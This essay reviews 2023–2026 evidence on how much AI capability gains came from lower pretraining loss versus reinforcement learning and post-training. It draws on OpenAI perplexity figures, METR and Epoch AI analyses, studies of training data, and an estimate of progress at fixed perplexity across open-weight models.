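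Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. This suggests that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

The flat stretch may hide some progress in pretraining. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If each new token covered 5% more text, a real improvement from 0.91 to 0.87 would look like no change. This doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, because both came after the switch.

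Over those three years, models improved a great deal while their base models stayed at about the same quality, so the first half of the test favors the forecast. But developers were also buying tasks and environments and paying for graders, so this doesn't mean the models improved without people.

Pachocki argues instead that these methods mostly "harness" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply what it knows. The pass@k studies and the experiments on factual recall fit this description fairly well. But "harness" seems to understate a 22-point gain, which was more than twice the gain from GPT-4.5's better base model.

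Kaplan concludes that a low pretraining loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out greater ability. Kaplan expects that if labs agreed to limit how far they reduce pretraining loss, as Pachocki proposes, some would pretrain smaller models and put more into post-training. That would make sense only if reinforcement learning can partly replace better pretraining.

### Why loss began to fall faster in 2026

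The second half of the test is whether better base models still make a difference. OpenAI's base models began improving quickly in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the chart.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the figures two days after OpenAI released them, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about eleven months at the later one. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss normally requires a larger increase in computing power.

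OpenAI published figures for only 13 models over four years, so the second line must rest on few points. The company acknowledges that the set of held-out code is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ord also points out that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may overstate how much their predictions have improved in general.

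If the acceleration is real, it may just be OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) thinks other explanations must do better than this one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud, which left enough time for another of the largest training runs, since outsiders estimate that each takes three to four months. On this account, OpenAI kept making ordinary research progress while its pretraining loss stayed flat, then applied that progress all together.

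The average over the whole period is then more informative than either line. Loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.732 in November 2026, or about 0.065 a year, which is three times the earlier rate but less than half the later one.

AI systems also helped with the research. According to 虎嗅网, one researcher on GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining said a key insight came from discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and another said an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI reported in the same month that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Developers train coding agents with reinforcement learning, so some of the recent improvement in pretraining may have come indirectly from practice on self-generated data. This makes it harder to separate the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

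### Whether models wrote some of the pretraining text

Self-generated data could have lowered the loss more directly if developers used it as pretraining text. Developers already reuse successful rollouts in mid-training, and coding agents produce large amounts of code that has passed tests. Training on this code should help a model predict other code, which is what OpenAI measured. The effect would be larger if agents had written some of the held-out code, because models predict text best when it resembles their training data.

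Kaplan writes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which is true in that developers measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins. But a base model can train on text written by an earlier model that had been through reinforcement learning. If that text helped lower the loss, part of the improvement would come from self-generated data and would not be evidence for the importance of human writing.

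Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. The company hasn't disclosed what data it used to train its recent base models, or how much of the text was model-generated. It also hasn't published a plot of loss against training compute, which Raschka would like to see. Without that plot, outsiders can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better data or algorithms.

Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated 300 trillion tokens of public human text. But Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the rule prescribes. At that upper limit, the same number of operations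 would use about 180 trillion tokens, more than half the stock. How soon text runs short may therefore depend on the ratio of text to parameters, which companies don't publish.

### Mathematics as a test case

Even in mathematics, the evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning can make pretraining unimportant. Mathematics should be the most favorable case, because a proof checker can grade a model's work almost perfectly.

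Results in competition mathematics support the case for reinforcement learning. Models approached perfect scores on the AIME in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. Its base model was about as good as GPT-4o's. R1-Zero's large gain on the same competition came entirely from reinforcement learning on a fixed base model.

Solving research problems in mathematics seems to have required models with lower log-perplexity. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and solutions began arriving one after another in the company's chat channels once log-perplexity reached about 0.76. The article says that major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear just below 0.8, and that on current trends another set might appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

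The timing suggests that better pretraining contributed, even in a subject so well suited to self-generated data, but it doesn't show how much. OpenAI was also doing more reinforcement learning over those months, and a model may need both a good base and extensive reinforcement learning to solve an open problem. A single sequence of models isn't enough to tell what would have happened if OpenAI had continued reinforcement learning on a base model at 0.90.

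A model can help find an answer that doesn't appear in human text. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody had written down a proof for a model to imitate. Silver and Sutton had already argued for learning from experience on the grounds that it could go beyond what humans have written. But Claude also began with pretraining on human writing, presumably including a great deal of mathematics.

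### What improved pretraining before 2026

Base models can improve for reasons other than better data, so their improvement alone doesn't show that human data still matters. To test whether data was responsible, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

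Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of roughly 44.

The pretraining collections contained human text throughout, but people got better at finding and filtering it. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, people were building collections from the whole web and using trained classifiers to predict which pages would help a model most.

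These results may not hold for large models. The biggest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. Patel and Han think data quality matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Filtering a large model's data too strictly also means training it on the same text dozens of times, which works less well than using more text of lower quality. Much of the value of new architectures was that they made huge runs possible, which a comparison of small runs can't measure.

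The experiment also doesn't test a shortage of data. By the 20-token rule, a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that. The factor of 12.0 comes from having better text to choose from. Patel and Han point out that developers can repeat that kind of improvement only so many times on a fixed stock of text. They didn't investigate whether synthetic text can extend the stock, but they have no particular reason to think it can't. They also relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better data mixes by testing many of them.

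### How fast models improve when the base model doesn't

The best estimate of progress at a fixed level of pretraining comes from models with published weights. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post from November 2026, studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of their base models on text published after all of them had finished training, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted

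index = a − b × (log-perplexity) + 6.9 × (release date in years),

where the index is Epoch AI's and a and b are constants. If two base models predict text equally well but the finished models came out a year apart, the newer one should score 6.9 points higher on average (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so progress at a fixed log-perplexity was 6.9/13.3, or 52%, as fast. The 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%.

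The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured log-perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which weakens Ord's objection to using code, at least for open models. Larger changes to the analysis, such as using models from only one company, moved the estimate more, but it stayed within the margin of error.

About half of the progress in open models therefore coincided with better base models, and the other half did not. This is good evidence that pretraining still matters and that models can improve faster than their base models do.

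But the second half need not come entirely from self-generated data. It covers everything after pretraining, and developers of open models often train them on answers from stronger ones. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of imitation can extend what a model can solve, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested. A stronger model may owe its ability partly to a better base model. A weaker model that imitates it then benefits from that better pretraining, but the log-perplexity of the weaker model's own base doesn't fall.

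Ivanov's estimate doesn't separate the effect of imitating stronger models from the rest. If imitation accounted for 2 of the 6.9 points, the share left for everything else would fall from 52% to 37%. Measuring the effect properly would require knowing which models trained on whose answers, and developers don't always reveal that.

However, imitation can't explain all the progress at a fixed loss. OpenAI probably had no much stronger model to imitate when it trained o1 and o3, yet the index rose by 22 points within a year of GPT-4o's release, so reinforcement learning may have produced unusually fast gains at first. Comparing this rise directly with 6.9 points a year is unreliable because the two figures come from different indices.

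Ivanov is unsure whether the 52% would apply to the leading closed models, and even less sure that it would hold if companies stopped improving their base models. The 19 models all came from a period when pretraining and post-training were improving together. A company that could only improve post-training might put far more into it, or its gains might run out.

### What forecasters expected

In 2025, people who agreed that developers would do much more reinforcement learning disagreed about the result. Among the optimists, Silver and Sutton expected experience to replace human data as the main source of new abilities. Many people also thought that developers had so far scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments, and that good ones would bring a jump in progress.

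In a post about "just one more RL scale-up", Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued that it expected better training environments to keep progress on its existing trend rather than cause a jump above it, because developers had been improving environments all along and the trend already included the benefit. One reader objected that models might soon build difficult environments themselves, which would let them speed up their own training.

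*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows that models now do much of this work, but it doesn't show that this has pushed progress above the trend. The evidence for a speed-up mostly concerns an earlier period. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, but for models released in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months, so it grew about 10-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds an acceleration, which roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

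Progress may have sped up again since. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as their earlier trend since October 2025, and many observers attribute this to AI helping with research. The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, with the pace roughly doubling at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both changes, taking effect later at Anthropic. If so, the industry's best models have stayed close to the faster trend that began in 2024, much as Redwood expected. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) allows for both causes, attributing some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning having made progress easier.

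*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that reinforcement learning would give a temporary boost. It used little compute at first, so developers could scale it up much faster than their total computing budget. For example, the compute used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning could have grown about 27-fold before it matched pretraining. After that point, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the rest of the budget. If the boost ended soon, it would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year in total.

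Progress has so far shown little sign of returning to the old pace. Time horizons kept doubling quickly through 2025, and nostalgebraist describes the faster trend as roughly straight. But by early 2026, when the boost might have been fading, OpenAI's base models had begun to improve again, so nobody can now tell whether reinforcement learning alone would have kept up the pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* contains some evidence for Ord's forecast that reinforcement learning would bring narrower skills than pretraining. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reinforcement learning expanded. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

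That is one benchmark, and there are counterexamples, such as DeepSeek-V3.2's improvement with tools it had never practised on. Benchmarks alone can't settle the question, because developers build training environments around similar tasks. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argued after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that models no longer lack intelligence, and that in most fields they now lack specialist know-how, working data pipelines and experiments.
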